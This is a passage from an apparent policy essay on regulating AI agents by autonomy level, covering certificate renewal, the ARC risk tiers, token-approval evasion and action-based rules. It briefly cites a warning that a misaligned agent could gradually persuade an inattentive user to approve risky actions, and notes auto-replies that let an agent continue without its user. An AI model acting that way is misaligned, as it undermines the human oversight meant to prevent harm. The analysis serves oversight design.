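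Renewing certificates is the biggest practical problem. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after its predecessor. At that pace, a product that always used the newest model would need about five renewals a year for model changes alone. Prompts and tools can change much more often. If a developer updated them every week and each review took two weeks, no certificate would cover the version on sale.

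Customers would also change the configuration by connecting their own tools and relaxing permissions. A certificate could instead cover a range of configurations, such as any tools that only read files, any prompts that leave the approval rules intact, and any sandbox without access to customer data. The scaffold could check at startup that the configuration was within this range, and warn the user or block startup if it wasn't. The range would work like the operating conditions for automated driving, and only changes outside it would require renewal.

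### Controls that depend on the level

A company can use the five levels without waiting for certificates. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026 by Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute, an organisation chooses the level that best fits its agent. It also scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, which include human supervision, reversibility, data sensitivity and control over other agents. The level and scores together place the agent in one of three tiers.

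| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2. Medium | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, an off switch, enhanced monitoring |
| 3. High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

The framework also calculates an average score, but the average never changes an agent's tier. An average of 1.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 2, but any agent with that average must score 2 on at least one dimension, which is already enough to put it in Tier 2.

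The effect of the level depends on the other risks.

| Autonomy | All other dimensions low | Highest other score is medium | Any other score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| L4 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| L5 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The failing-test agent works with internal code, which scores 2 for data sensitivity. If nothing else scores higher, case 2 is in Tier 2. Case 3 stays in Tier 2 if someone watches and can intervene, but moves to Tier 3 if nobody does. Case 5 is in Tier 3 because it runs at L5. Moving from case 2 to case 5 would add outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and might require the board's approval. If the agent had access to regulated data, all three cases would be in Tier 3 regardless of level.

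ARC's own examples show the same pattern. A decision support system at L1 or L2, such as one that advises doctors, is in Tier 3 because it may use regulated data, while agents that handle purchases and payments at L3 are in Tier 2. The Tier 2 placement looks wrong, though. Under the rubric, agents with full authority to execute transactions score 3 for authority to act, but the payment agents in the example score 1, the score for read-only or advisory tools. A 3 would have put them in Tier 3. The framework's creators acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a company that scores its own agents has a reason to choose the lower number.

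### Evasion by a token approval

Any rule that becomes stricter when no person is involved gives developers a reason to add a person who does nothing useful. Suppose the developer of case 3 adds one prompt at the start of each run: "Allow the agent to complete this job?" The user clicks "yes" and leaves. In ARC, the developer could then claim L4 and a medium score for supervision, which would move the agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2 even though it would still run unattended and be just as likely to merge a bad fix.

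Role-based definitions are easy to evade in this way if they count any approval as involvement. Code inspection can also give the wrong result. Cihon and colleagues note that an AutoGen agent set to consult its user at every step may still continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. An inspector who checked only the first setting would give the lowest autonomy rank to an agent that can continue without a reply from its user.

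Adding useless approval clicks does not change the result of a capability test, because a script can do the clicking. But the test measures what the agent can do, and a law on deployed systems may need a measure of whether a person can prevent harm. Counting approvals in usage data would not provide one, since the count would include the useless clicks.

A better rule could test the approval itself by requiring the developer to plant dangerous commands and show that typical users refuse most of them. If the required rate were 80%, the permission prompts in Anthropic's study would have failed by a wide margin, while the company's reviewing model would have passed. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether they want a person to approve the agent's actions to prevent harm or to ensure that somebody is accountable. A reviewing model can help prevent harm, but accountability requires a person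 with real authority over the agent.

Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The approval step could then fail even if the developer designed it in good faith, and only tests with real users over long sessions would reveal the failure.

### What an inspector can use

The three definitions have different strengths as legal tests.

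| Definition | Can an inspector check it? | Does it resist a token approval? | Does it survive a model update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Yes, with access to the code and settings | Only if it records what people approve | Yes, but it can miss new risks |
| Role-based | Partly, from the design and instructions | Only if someone tests the approvals | Yes, if the new model still behaves as the role requires |
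| Behavioural | Yes, but only by running the agent | Yes in capability tests, no in approval counts | No, it needs new tests |

Regulators can get access to commercial code more easily than researchers can. Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include Claude Code and Codex. The Office can inspect companies' premises, bring in outside experts, and order companies to explain their systems and provide access to them. These powers are enforceable through fines and daily penalties.

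For a deployed agent, the most useful legal test would start with the person's role, because the law needs to assign duties to somebody. It should describe that role for each action, as in "an engineer approves every merge", without giving an autonomy level number. An inspector can check in the scaffold that no merge runs without that approval, and the result stays the same when the model changes. Tests with planted faults can then show whether the engineer notices them. The structural evidence from the scaffold and the behavioural evidence from the tests would both support the claim about the engineer's role, and each could be challenged separately.

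### The case for leaving levels out

If a rule names the actions a person must approve, it gains little from also specifying the system's level of autonomy. The AI Act already contains such a rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions, including for some law enforcement uses, but it doesn't depend on how autonomous the system is.

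Lawmakers can't write a rule like this for every action of a general-purpose agent, since a command line allows almost anything, but they can group actions by their consequences. This would help cover cases they didn't foresee, which supporters of levels can fairly cite as an advantage of levels. For example, a rule could require either human approval or a tested way to undo the change whenever an agent alters customer records, spends more than a set amount or releases software to the public. The rule would apply equally to cases 2, 3 and 5, and developers couldn't avoid it by adding sub-agents or switching models.

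Such a rule also has drawbacks, because somebody must decide which actions belong on the list, and an agent could cause harm through many small actions that each stay below the limit. Human involvement would still matter, because the rule has to distinguish a merge that an engineer approved from one that nobody saw. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, keeps autonomy for a similar reason but makes it one of four dimensions, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A regulator could use such a profile to decide which agents to inspect first, and leave legal duties to rules about particular actions.
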